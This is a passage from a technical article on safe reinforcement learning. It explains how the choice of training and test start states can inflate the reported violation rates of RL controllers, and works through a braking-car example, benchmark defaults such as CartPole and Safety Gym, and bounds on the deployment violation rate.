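# How the choice of training start states can inflate the reported safety of reinforcement-learning controllers

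## Start states, safe sets and what a safety result claims

Reinforcement learning (RL) builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts, a numerical score (the reward) grades the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to earn more reward. Researchers try the method on robots, cars and chemical reactors, where a wrong action can damage equipment or injure people. A branch of the field, safe RL, therefore adds safety conditions to the reward, such as a temperature that a reactor may not exceed or a gap that a car has to keep. Papers in safe RL often report how frequently a trained controller broke such a condition over many test runs. The choice of start states for those runs affects the reported figure, sometimes by a lot, even when the controller is unchanged.

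### Episodes and their first states

A *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the temperature and concentration in a reactor. An *action* is what the controller can set, such as a valve or a brake. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions, and the trained policy is the controller. Training and testing both happen in *episodes*. Each episode begins with a *reset*, which puts the system into a start state. The policy then chooses an action, the system moves to its next state, and this repeats until a failure, a goal or a time limit ends the episode.

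In simulation, the reset is ordinary program code. The *Env* reference page for Gymnasium, a software interface for RL environments, describes a reset function that generates a new starting state, often with some randomness so that the learning program explores. The *start-state distribution* is the probability distribution from which that state is drawn, and the *start region* is the set of states it can produce. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes the start-state distribution ρ in its formal definition of the problem, alongside the dynamics, the reward and the episode length, so two papers that use the same reactor model but reset it differently are solving different problems.

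Training, testing and deployment each have their own start-state distribution. The policy learns from episodes whose first states are drawn from the training distribution, and evaluators count violations in episodes that start from the test distribution. The deployment distribution describes the states in which the controller takes over in real use, and it is often not well known.

These distributions can differ on purpose. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a controller by starting half of the episodes in the environment's usual start states and half in regions that a verification program has traced back from failures. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) also departs from the usual start states, to speed up learning. It estimates how dangerous a start state is from how soon episodes that begin there end.

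There is theory behind the practice. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write μ for the distribution on which an algorithm trains and ρ for the one on which they judge the result. Their bound on the reward lost under ρ contains the factor

max over s of d(s) / μ(s),

where d(s) is the (discounted) share of time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from ρ. If μ gives no probability to a state that the optimal policy visits, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A sharper version replaces μ(s) with the share of time that the current policy spends in s, so a start elsewhere still helps if the policy gets to s by itself. The theorem concerns reward in problems with finitely many states. It does not mention safety, but it gives a reason to train on a broad distribution even when the test will be a narrow one.

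### A condition at every step, or a budget on average

A *state constraint* is a condition that the state must meet at every step. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, write it as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t ≥ 0, where the function h is positive when the state breaks the condition. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes in which the state breaks a constraint at least once. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the complement, which is the share of episodes in which every state satisfies every constraint. It measures this share over 10,000 test episodes per method, 1,000 for each of ten training runs.

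A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) makes a weaker demand. Each step carries a cost, and the policy has to maximise reward while the expected total cost, averaged over start states, stays under a budget ξ:

E[V_c(s₀)] ≤ ξ, with s₀ drawn from ρ,

where V_c(s₀) is the expected sum of (discounted) costs in an episode that begins in s₀. Suppose a crash costs 1, and a policy always crashes from 5% of the starts and never from the others. Leaving discounting aside, its expected cost is 0.05, and it passes a budget of 0.1. If the reset draws the difficult starts 20% of the time, the same policy fails. Wachi and colleagues set the CMDP budget beside stricter conditions, and the start-state distribution enters each of them differently.

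| Requirement | Condition | What the start-state distribution does |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on expected cost (CMDP) | Expected total cost ≤ ξ | Weights the starts, so cheap ones offset costly ones |
| Cap on the chance of any violation | Probability that some state in the episode is unsafe ≤ ξ | Weights the starts in the same way |
| Constraint at every step | The constraint holds at each step with probability 1 | Decides which starts count at all; one that ρ never draws is exempt |

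The chance of any violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the violation rate at or below 1%, as long as ρ stays the same.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected costs because they spread the danger of one state over a whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance at every moment, and a good average gap does not undo a collision. Averaging across episodes raises a similar problem. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared four training methods in Craftax, a survival game in which killing a harmless animal was one of the violations. The methods showed similar trade-offs between mean return and mean violation rate,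 but differed in their worst tenth of episodes. At equal mean return, those episodes had 1.04 violations each for an agent limited to one violation in every episode, 1.14 for an agent with a CMDP-style budget of one on average, and 2.20 for an agent that only weighed penalties against reward. The gap between 1.04 and 1.14 is small and rests on three training runs per setting, but the doubling to 2.20 is stronger evidence of a difference. A budget on an average suits quantities that accumulate, such as energy use, but is a poor fit for crashes.

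### The car and the obstacle

A car drives towards a stopped obstacle. Its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, from 0 to 100 m, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. It can brake at no more than 6 m/s², and the brakes respond at once. The state constraint is d ≥ 0: the car may stop right at the obstacle but go no further. At full braking it needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to stop, so it can avoid a crash only if

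d ≥ v²/12.

At 30 m/s, the stopping distance is 75 m. A car 60 m from the obstacle at this speed satisfies the constraint and will keep satisfying it for more than two seconds, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Even if it brakes fully from the first instant, it reaches the obstacle after 2.8 seconds, at 13 m/s.

A *control invariant set* is a set of states from each of which some allowed action keeps the next state in the set (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023, *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*). The states in which the car stands still short of the obstacle form such a set. So do all states with d ≥ v²/6, because a car in that set can brake at 3 m/s² and remain in it. The states with d ≥ 0 do not, because they include the car at 60 m, which cannot stop before the obstacle.

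The *feasible set* contains all states from which some controller can satisfy the constraints forever. It is the largest control invariant set within the constraints. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) also requires a feasible region to satisfy the constraints and be control invariant. For the car, the feasible set is d ≥ v²/12, which fills three quarters of the rectangle of distances and speeds.

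The *policy's safe set* is the set of states from which a particular policy never breaks the constraints. It is always a subset of the feasible set, because no policy can be safe from a start outside the feasible set. For example, a gentle policy that always brakes at 3 m/s² from the first moment is safe only where d ≥ v²/6. At 20 m/s it needs 67 m to stop, while full braking needs 33 m. *Coverage* is the share of the feasible set, or of a stated test region, that lies in the policy's safe set. The gentle policy covers about 73% of the feasible set by area.

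Yu and colleagues obtain both sets from one quantity, the worst value that h takes along a trajectory:

V(s) = max over t of h(s_t), starting from s under the given policy.

The policy's safe set contains the states where V(s) ≤ 0. The feasible set contains the states where some policy achieves V(s) ≤ 0. With h = −d, and if the calculation continues past the obstacle, V(s) is v²/6 − d under the gentle policy and v²/12 − d under full braking. For the car at 60 m and 30 m/s, full braking gives V(s) = 15, so the car would stop 15 m beyond the point of impact.

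The meaning of "safe set" varies between papers, which causes confusion. Yu and colleagues and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) use it for the states that meet the constraint now. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the feasible set, the states from which a controller doing its best cannot be forced into failure. The doomed car at 60 m is in the safe set under the first definition but not under the second.

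### Two forms of the confound

A policy is safe for a start region if the whole region lies inside the policy's safe set. König and colleagues define a safe policy as one that stays safe up to a fixed number of steps from every state in a stated start set. Yang and colleagues require the policy's safe set to include all possible initial states. A designer can meet either requirement by enlarging the policy's safe set or by shrinking the start region, but only enlarging the safe set improves the controller. A low violation rate can likewise result from either change.

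A restricted test region leaves out hard starts. If every test begins at least 70 m away and at no more than 20 m/s, neither the gentle policy nor a policy that brakes fully ever crashes. Both get the same safety result, although the gentle policy fails from more than a quarter of the feasible set.

The choice of start states can also inflate the safety that a formal proof appears to show. König and colleagues worked on MountainCarContinuous, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A policy passes if it provably reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, they turned a failing policy into one that passes from all the start positions defined by the environment, and they note that related proofs start from only 15–30% of those positions. A proof from 15% of the positions is still valid, but it establishes much less than a proof from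 all of them, which is itself limited to the range that the environment's designers chose.

A policy may not learn to handle hard starts if its training episodes never begin from them. Suppose training episodes begin only where d ≥ v²/6. A policy that settles early on braking at 3 m/s² stays inside that region and never crashes, so nothing in its training favours braking harder. If it starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it crashes, although harder braking could have stopped it in about 33 m. Random exploration may carry some training episodes out of the region, so this gap in what the policy learns is likely but not certain.

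Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the objective. An RL algorithm optimises average performance over a distribution of start states that the user picks, whereas safe controller design aims for the largest possible set of states from which the system stays safe. A policy can therefore do well from common start states and fail from rare ones where a better policy would stay safe. Yu and colleagues prove that the safe set of any policy that meets their constraint is the whole feasible set, but the proof requires the start region to contain that set.

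The same few lines of reset code often restrict the start states in both training and testing. The test then omits the same starts that training omitted, so we should expect a violation rate of zero from both good and poor controllers.

### Which starts an evaluation may leave out

Some restriction on start states is legitimate. Every controller crashes from 60 m at 30 m/s, so a crash there is no evidence against any of them. Yu and colleagues say that start states are commonly drawn uniformly from all states that currently meet the constraint, and that this inevitably includes infeasible ones. For the car, a crash would already be unavoidable in a quarter of the draws before the controller acts.

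Excluding starts from which failure is certain also helps training. Bo and colleagues, who work on a simulated chemical reactor, sample their training starts inside a control invariant set. From outside the largest such set, no action can bring the system back, so the episode teaches little about staying safe. A similar point appears in So and colleagues' work on worst-case training, in which an adversary keeps choosing the hardest start. If the adversary can pick a snowstorm and a speed at which loss of grip is certain, all policies score equally badly and the algorithm has nothing to improve.

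This reasoning justifies omitting only the starts outside the feasible set. Bo and colleagues prefer the largest control invariant set but accept any control invariant set. For the car, the set d ≥ v²/6 would qualify, but it excludes about 27% of the feasible set. The car can recover from all of these excluded states, but only by braking harder than 3 m/s². Anyone judging a safety result should therefore compare the chosen set with the feasible set, as well as checking that it is control invariant.

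The comparison is seldom as easy as it is for the car. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of the traditional grid-based method at about six state dimensions, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So and colleagues observe that, when the dynamics are deterministic, a start is certainly feasible if some policy stays safe in a trial run from it, but a crash may be due to the policy rather than the start. A designer who deletes starts because early controllers crashed there may therefore be deleting feasible ones.

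Infeasible starts still have some use. *FAITH* (2026) treats starts inside and outside the feasible set as separate regimes, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets a different goal for each, maximising return within the constraint where the state is feasible and minimising future violations where it is not. From 60 m at 30 m/s, full braking still ends in an impact, but at 13 m/s instead of the gentle policy's 23 m/s. An evaluation can exclude such starts from the violation rate and still report the impact speed.

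## How the choice of start states changes the reported violation rate

To interpret a violation rate, a reader has to know the distribution of start states used to measure it. Some papers give this distribution in the experimental section or an appendix. Otherwise, the reader has to check the environment's documentation, then the reset code, and finally the evaluation script, because each can override the one before.

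### Start ranges in the documentation

CartPole is a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page in the Gymnasium documentation, each episode starts with all four values drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05. An episode ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12° (0.2095 radians) or the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track.

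If we treat these two limits as state constraints, every episode starts well inside them. The pole starts at most 2.9° from upright, less than a quarter of the limit, and the cart starts at most 2% of the way to the edge. The start region covers 0.5% of the rectangle of permitted positions and angles. Some states outside the start region are infeasible. For example, a pole that leans 11.9° and is falling outwards fast will pass 12° whatever the cart does. But the absence of failures from the default starts is only evidence that a controller can keep a nearly upright pole upright.

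An evaluator can widen the range without editing the environment, because the reset accepts a lower and an upper bound. The Farama Foundation's example uses −0.1 and 0.1. The same bounds apply to all four numbers, so widening them to spread the cart along its track also tips the pole. Any bound above 0.2095 produces some starts that already break the angle limit. To test from a cart near the edge with an upright pole, the evaluator has to write a separate reset. Two papers can both use "CartPole-v1" with different bounds, and only the reset call in the evaluation script shows the difference.

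The default start states for simulated walking robots are similarly narrow. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) calls the default start distribution in many locomotion benchmarks nearly deterministic. It reports that the standard locomotion environments in PyBullet, a physics simulator, draw each joint angle uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1.

Reporting the range of start states is more useful than describing them in words. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) presents 16 safety tasks in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot must move without touching obstacles or crossing boundaries. The program resets and shuffles the world at the start of each episode, while the number and types of obstacles stay the same. This shows that the starts vary, but a reader has to check the source code to find out how close to an obstacle they can be. That distance matters for the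 result because Gronauer counts a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over the start-state distribution, is under a limit at the end of training.

### Minimum distances from hazards

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses a flat arena towards a goal and has to stay out of danger zones. The code in *engine.py* scatters the robot and the objects at each reset. It gives each one a *keepout*, a reserved radius around its centre. The program places the robot first and then the objects, one at a time, at random positions. It rejects a position if the distance to anything already placed is smaller than the sum of the two keepouts plus an optional margin, which is zero by default. After 100 failed attempts for one object, the program discards the whole layout and starts again, up to 10,000 times.

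The robot and the hazards each have a default keepout of 0.4, so their centres start at least 0.8 apart. A hazard has a radius of 0.3, which leaves at least 0.5 between the robot's centre and the hazard's edge. The arena measures 4 by 4 in the same units. Keepouts determine the minimum distances for other objects in the same way.

| Object | Size | Keepout | Minimum distance from the robot at the start, centre to centre |
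|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard (a zone on the floor) | radius 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pillar (fixed) | radius 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Vase (movable) | half-width 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gremlin (circles at radius 0.3) | half-width 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The reset also computes the cost of the start state and raises an error if it is not zero, so no episode can begin in violation. It randomizes the robot's position and heading but not its speed, and a comment in *engine.py* lists random joint positions as a to-do. For the car in front of the obstacle, the equivalent rule would start every episode with the car at a standstill and some space ahead.

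This restriction leaves less of the policy's behaviour untested in Safety Gym than it would for the car. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, so the robot has to pass the hazards many times. But the policy determines the robot's speed and direction as it approaches them, so a cautious policy may never move the robot fast towards a hazard half a metre away. The violation rate then does not show how the policy would respond if a push, or a late handover from another controller, put the robot in that state.

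All these numbers are defaults that each task's configuration can replace. The configuration can also fix the robot's coordinates or heading. The layout randomisation setting in *engine.py* is worth checking. If it is off, the program resets its random number generator to the same value before each layout, so a test of 1,000 episodes consists of 1,000 runs from one start state.

Safety-Gymnasium offers versions of the same tasks, and its documentation gives the start ranges by difficulty level. Its *Goal* page describes a task where the robot drives to a goal. The robot and the objects have uniformly random positions in a square from −1 to 1 at level 0, from −1.5 to 1.5 at level 1, and from −2 to 2 at level 2. Level 0 has no costs, level 1 has eight hazards, and level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that also incur costs. Because its square is larger, level 2 has fewer hazards per unit of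 area than level 1 (0.63 against 0.89), but with the vases included it has 1.25 cost-incurring objects per unit of area. If a policy has different violation rates at levels 1 and 2, the cause may be the spacing, the number of objects or the vases, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Safety-Gymnasium gives a different usual value for the keepout, the object's radius. A hazard incurs a cost when the robot's distance from the hazard's centre is at most the hazard's size. If the minimum distance is again the sum of the two keepouts, the smallest gap between the robot's centre and a hazard's edge equals the robot's own keepout. To find the actual distance, a reader has to combine the agent's parameters, which include the robot's permitted areas, fixed locations, keepout and heading, with the placement options, which include the limits of the arena and the extra margin.

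Some tasks start the robot in almost the same place every time. Level 0 of the Race task in Safety-Gymnasium draws the robot's starting position from a box 0.175 wide and 0.35 long, and gives it a random heading. The box has less than 1/250 of the area of the level-2 square in the goal task. Level 0 of Race has no costs, so the small box does not inflate the reported safety there. In a task with costs, a similar box would test the policy on essentially one approach to the first obstacle.

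If the code that sets the start states is hard to follow, an evaluator can sample start states instead. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium both save the layout after each reset. A few thousand resets, with no policy running, are enough to plot the robot's starting distance from the nearest hazard. The plot also includes the effects of rejected layouts, which a documented range leaves out.

### Rules outside the reset function

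A designer may compute a set of states from which safe control is possible and sample the starts from it, as Bo and colleagues do for training on their reactor. To reproduce this start rule, a reader needs the set itself (as an equation or a data file), the sampling distribution inside it, and the tolerance at its edge. "We sampled from a control invariant set" is not enough, because a system can have many such sets, as the car does.

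An evaluation script can also change the start-state distribution by discarding episodes after they have run. Some reasons for discarding an episode, such as a computer crash, are harmless, but others correlate with danger. If a script skips an episode because the simulator failed during a violent collision, it removes a violation from the count. *engine.py* sets the reward after a physics error, to −10 by default, so a program that records only costs could count such an episode as safe. By default, the engine also ends an episode early if it cannot find room for a new goal. The robot then has fewer steps to break a constraint, but the run still counts as one episode.

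An evaluator should therefore report how many starts the reset proposed, how many it rejected, and how many episodes ended for each reason. Without these numbers, the reader cannot tell whether the reported rate covers all the starts in the documented range.

### One braking policy under different start rules

The car from the previous section can show how large the effect is. Suppose a policy always brakes at 5 m/s², a little less than the 6 m/s² the brakes can deliver. The car then needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it crashes from every start with d < v²/10. The calculations that follow keep this policy fixed and change only the start-state distribution.

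The rectangle of distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s has an area of 100 × 30 = 3,000. With uniform starts, the violation rate is the share of this area from which the car crashes:

∫₀³⁰ v²/10 dv = 30³/30 = 900, and 900/3,000 = 30%.

Part of this area is infeasible. Even full braking fails where d < v²/12, which covers

∫₀³⁰ v²/12 dv = 30³/36 = 750.

The feasible set has the remaining area of 2,250. Within it, the policy crashes from the strip between v²/12 and v²/10, which has an area of 900 − 750 = 150. If the evaluator draws starts uniformly from the feasible set, the violation rate is

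150/2,250 = 6.7%.

Now suppose every test starts at least 50 m from the obstacle and at no more than 20 m/s. At 20 m/s the policy needs 40 m to stop, so it never crashes, and the violation rate is 0%.

The same calculation works for the gentle policy, which brakes at 3 m/s², and for full braking.

| Uniform starts from | Brakes at 3 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle | 45.6% | 30% | 25% |
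| Feasible set (d ≥ v²/12) | 27.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Smaller control invariant set (d ≥ v²/6) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |

All three policies have a violation rate of zero when they start in the smaller control invariant set. When they start in the last region, the gentle policy's rate is only slightly higher than those of the other two, which are indistinguishable. Only the feasible set gives the best possible controller a rate of zero while showing that the other two can improve.

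Small changes in a range can matter as much as a change of region. If distances are uniform from 0 to 100 m and speeds are uniform from 0 to some maximum V (up to 30 m/s), the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² has a violation rate of

(1/(100V)) × ∫₀^V v²/10 dv = V²/3,000.

Reducing the highest start speed from 30 to 15 m/s cuts the reported violation rate from 30% to 7.5%. A paper might mention this change only briefly, in an appendix.

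Experiments with trained policies show effects of a similar size, though the clearest ones measure reward rather than violations. Reda and colleagues trained simulated robots from narrow starts, then tested the same policies from wider ones. A two-legged walker scored 2,459 from the narrow starts, 644 when the starts covered 30% of each joint's mechanical range, and 10 when they covered all of it. The score of HalfCheetah, a flat robot with one front and one back leg, dropped much less, from 2,808 to 2,118. The researchers attribute this to the robot's shape, which lets it settle into a stable position on the ground from many starts.

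However, a wider range of start states is not necessarily a harder test. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) tested a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target, and multiplied its start states by up to 100. A policy trained with 100 random seeds scored almost the same with a multiplier of 20 (−50.3) as from the usual starts (−49.7). Its score dropped noticeably only at a multiplier of 100, to −58.9. Evaluators should therefore look for the states that are difficult to control and check whether the range includes them.

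These two studies are several years old, but Yu and colleagues' work on rare start states shows that the problem was still current in 2026.

### When the start region is too wide

A wide start region can also mislead, in the direction of too much apparent danger. Of the 30% violation rate over the whole rectangle, 25 percentage points come from starts that no controller could save. Let u be the share of test starts that are infeasible, and r the violation rate among the feasible ones. The reported rate is then

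u + (1 − u) × r = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.30.

Suppose an engineer improves the policy from 5 to 6 m/s². This eliminates all avoidable crashes, but the reported rate only falls from 30% to 25%. Someone who saw the two rates without knowing u would conclude that the controller is still poor and the improvement was modest.

Comparisons between papers can even rank controllers in the wrong order. If one paper tests full braking over the whole rectangle and another tests the gentle policy only from d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, they report violation rates of 25% and 2.2%. The gentle policy then appears more than ten times as safe, although it is the worse controller.

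In the results of Reda and colleagues, a low score could likewise reflect a hard test or a poor policy, and their experiment helps to separate the two. They also trained walkers from the full range of joint angles, and these scored 585 from that range. Most of the drop from 2,459 to 10 therefore occurs even with training on the wide starts. The remaining difference, between 585 and 10, is only a rough estimate of how much narrow training lowered the score, because a better training method might have scored more than 585 from the same starts. For HalfCheetah, the policy from narrow training did slightly better on the wide starts than the one trained on them (2,118 against 2,002), so narrow training did no visible harm. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy from narrow training did much worse (1,647 against 3,139).

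Evaluators sometimes try to remove hopeless starts by discarding episodes that fail almost immediately. The car shows why this gives a number that is hard to interpret. In the first second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² travels v − 2.5 metres if it starts at 5 m/s or more. Discarding all crashes within that second removes an area of 379 from the rectangle, and the rate becomes

(900 − 379)/(3,000 − 379) = 19.9%.

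Nearly all of the discarded starts were infeasible, but about half of the infeasible area is still in the test. The resulting violation rate of 19.9% lies between the rate over the feasible set (6.7%) and the rate over the whole rectangle (30%), and a different cut-off time would have given a different figure.

A short time limit has a similar effect. If episodes end after two seconds, a car that starts at 10 m/s or more crashes within the limit only if d < 2v − 10. Slower cars stop within two seconds, so all of their crashes count. The total area is 33 + 600 = 633, and the reported rate falls from 30% to 21.1%. The remaining crashes are not counted because they happen after the episode ends. A time limit should be long enough for a violation that is already unavoidable to occur.

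### Combining the rates of several start regions

If an evaluator knows the violation rate for each part of the start region, simple arithmetic gives the rate for any combination of the parts. Divide the start states into regions that do not overlap. Let w₁, w₂, … be the shares of episodes that begin in each region, and r₁, r₂, … the violation rates of those episodes. The overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

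The violation rate is an average over start states, weighted by how likely the start-state distribution is to pick each one. The policy and the system determine how often a violation follows from each state. The same policy can therefore have a rate of 30% in one paper and 0% in another, without an error in either, because the papers use different start-state distributions.

It also translates a test result into a deployment rate. Let ε be the share of deployment starts that fall outside the test region, r_in the violation rate inside it and r_out the rate outside. Then

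R_dep = (1 − ε) × r_in + ε × r_out.

Take the test region d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, where the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² never crashes. It has an area of 50 × 20 = 1,000 and lies entirely inside the feasible set, so the rest of the feasible set has an area of 1,250. All 150 units of avoidable crashes are in this remainder, and 150/1,250 = 12%. If 98% of deployment starts fall in the test region and 2% fall uniformly in the rest of the feasible set, the deployment rate is

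0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.0024 = 0.24%.

The test recorded no crashes, but about one in 417 deployment episodes ends in one. At that rate, a controller with 100,000 takeovers a year would have about 240 crashes.

The 12% figure assumes that the unusual starts are spread evenly, which may not be true. If a human driver tends to hand over control at the last moment, most of the 2% could lie in the strip between v²/12 and v²/10, and the deployment violation rate would approach 2%. If the unusual starts are all at walking pace and some distance away, the rate would be close to zero. An operator may be able to estimate ε from records of when and where the controller takes over, but estimating r_out requires testing the controller from those states.

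If another 0.1% of deployment starts are infeasible, they add 0.1 percentage points to the crash rate under every controller. Preventing these crashes requires changes outside the controller, such as better brakes or an earlier handover.

The formula also applies to average costs in place of violation rates. In one Bullet-Safety-Gym task, a ball has to move in a circle without leaving a safety zone. The best method that Gronauer tested there kept the average cost at 97% of the limit, so it passed. Suppose that 3% of the starts came instead from a region where the average cost is twice the limit. The new average would be 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.001 times the limit, and the same policy would fail. Many of the other results in that comparison are also within 10% of the limit. This is expected when a policy is trained to earn as much reward as the limit allows, but it means that a small change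 in the start states can change whether the policy passes.

### A bound on the deployment rate

To use the mixture formula, an evaluator needs a violation rate for each region. Without all of these rates, the evaluator can still bound the violation rate in deployment if the test distribution covers every state in which deployment can begin.

Let c(s) be the probability that an episode from start state s breaks a constraint. For the car it is always 0 or 1. Write p_test and p_dep for the probability densities of the test and deployment starts. The two violation rates are averages of the same function with different weights:

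R_test = ∫ c(s) p_test(s) ds and R_dep = ∫ c(s) p_dep(s) ds.

Suppose there is a number C such that p_dep(s) ≤ C × p_test(s) for every state s. In words, no start state is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the test. Since c(s) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and integrate:

R_dep = ∫ c(s) p_dep(s) ds ≤ C × ∫ c(s) p_test(s) ds = C × R_test.

C is at least 1 because both densities integrate to 1. The argument assumes that the policy, the system's behaviour and the episode length are the same in the test and in deployment. It applies to the exact test rate, and estimating that rate from a limited number of episodes adds sampling error.

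For example, the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² has a violation rate of 6.7% when tested with uniform starts from the feasible set. Suppose that deployment starts are instead uniform over the feasible states from 20 to 30 m/s. These states cover 472 of the feasible set's area of 2,250, so each is 2,250/472 = 4.8 times as likely in deployment as in the test. The bound is 4.8 × 6.7%, or about 32%. The actual deployment rate is 22%. It would equal the bound if all the crashes in the test came from fast starts, but some came from slower ones.

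A low average violation rate over a wide test region is weak evidence about any small part of it, and the bound becomes useless when deployment concentrates on such a part. For example, the gentle policy has a rate of 2.2% from d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s. If deployment always begins at 50–60 m and 18–20 m/s, all starts are inside the tested region, but C is 1,000/20 = 50, which puts the bound above 100%. The actual risk is also high, since the policy crashes from 85% of those starts.

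The bound gives no information about start states that the test never draws. If p_test(s) = 0 and p_dep(s) > 0, no finite C satisfies the condition. In the example with 2% unusual starts, the deployment density outside the test region is only 0.02/1,250 = 0.000016, but the test density there is zero, so no finite C is large enough. The test violation rate of zero doesn't change this. The bound on reward by Agarwal and colleagues fails for the same reason when the training distribution misses a state that matters.

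No better proof could close this gap, because the test rate does not depend on c(s) where p_test(s) is zero. Policies with very different deployment rates can therefore have the same test result. However, an episode also passes through states other than its start, and what happens after each one shows how the policy would do if it started there, provided that the policy's actions depend only on the current state. Across all starts in the test region d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, the car that brakes at 5 m/s² passes through states outside the region with a total area of 533 before it stops. If none of these runs has a violation, those states are safe too.

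An area of 717 in the feasible set remains that no test episode ever reaches. Consider three policies that all brake at 5 m/s² wherever the test episodes go, and differ only in the remaining states:

- one brakes at 6 m/s² there, and its deployment rate is 0%;
- one continues to brake at 5 m/s², and its deployment rate is 0.24%;
- one accelerates there, and its deployment rate is about 1.1%.

All three have a test rate of exactly zero, and no number of extra episodes from the same start region would tell them apart.

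What an evaluator can still do is to assume the worst about the starts that the test omits. If a share ε of deployment starts lies outside the test region, and inside it the deployment density is at most C times the test density, then

R_dep ≤ C × R_test + ε.

With a test rate of zero and ε = 2%, this gives a bound of 2%, more than eight times the actual rate of 0.24%. The bound cannot go below ε, however low the rate inside the test region is.

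Adding a few test starts from the omitted part tightens the bound considerably. Suppose the evaluator draws 90% of the test starts uniformly from the old region and 10% uniformly from the rest of the feasible set. The policy that brakes at 5 m/s² then has a test rate of 0.10 × 12% = 1.2%. The largest density ratio is 0.98/0.90 = 1.09, inside the old region, and the bound falls to 1.3%. If the evaluator also reports the rate for each region, 0% in the old region and 12% in the rest, the mixture formula gives the deployment rate of 0.24% directly.

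## What a controller fails to learn when training starts are restricted

The braking policies in the previous section stayed fixed while the test changed. The choice of start states can also affect which policy training produces, because a training algorithm compares candidate policies only on the states its episodes reach.

### Braking levels that training cannot tell apart

Suppose training episodes start only from the region d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, and the policy has one adjustable number, the constant deceleration a. The hardest start in this region is 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car stops in time from there if 20²/(2a) ≤ 50, which means a ≥ 4 m/s². Every braking level from 4 to 6 m/s² therefore produces no crashes in training, although the policies' safe sets differ in size.

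| Braking level | Violation rate from the training region | Coverage of the feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 2.2% | 73% |
| 4 m/s² | 0% | 84% |
| 5 m/s² | 0% | 93% |
| 6 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

If the reward penalises uncomfortable braking, training favours 4 m/s², the weakest braking level that never leads to a crash from the training starts. The resulting policy crashes from 29% of the feasible starts outside the training region.

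Many RL algorithms improve a policy by estimating a slope, which is the change in the average result when a parameter changes slightly. Over the restricted region, the slope of the violation rate is zero for all braking levels above 4 m/s². With uniform starts from the whole feasible set and a between 4.5 and 6 m/s², the violation rate is

(4,500/a − 750)/2,250 = 2/a − 1/3.

At a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², the slope of the crash rate is −2/a² = −0.08, so braking harder by 0.1 m/s² lowers the crash rate by about 0.8 percentage points. An algorithm can follow this slope up to 6 m/s².

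If one training episode in 1,000 starts uniformly from the feasible set and the rest start from the restricted region, the slope is 1,000 times smaller than when every episode starts uniformly from the feasible set. A policy that brakes at 5 m/s² then crashes about once in 15,000 episodes. These rare starts still provide some information about hard braking, which training would lack if the start region excluded them.

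Exploration can partly make up for restricted starts. Early in training the car brakes too late, so its episodes pass through states closer to the obstacle than any start state. But if the controller can only brake, no episode exceeds 20 m/s, and training never visits the feasible states above that speed, which make up 21% of the feasible set. The policy network still outputs actions for these states by extrapolating from slower ones, and those actions may or may not be adequate.

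A real policy network has many parameters and can brake differently in different states. Good behaviour in the training region is then even weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the network's output in unvisited states can change without affecting its training result.

### An average over starts and the largest safe set

So and colleagues put the mismatch described in the first section into two formulas. They write θ for a start condition, which fixes the start state and may also fix other features, such as how slippery the road is. The score J(π, θ) is 0 if policy π stays safe from θ and −1 if it fails. Standard RL maximises the average score,

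E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from ρ,

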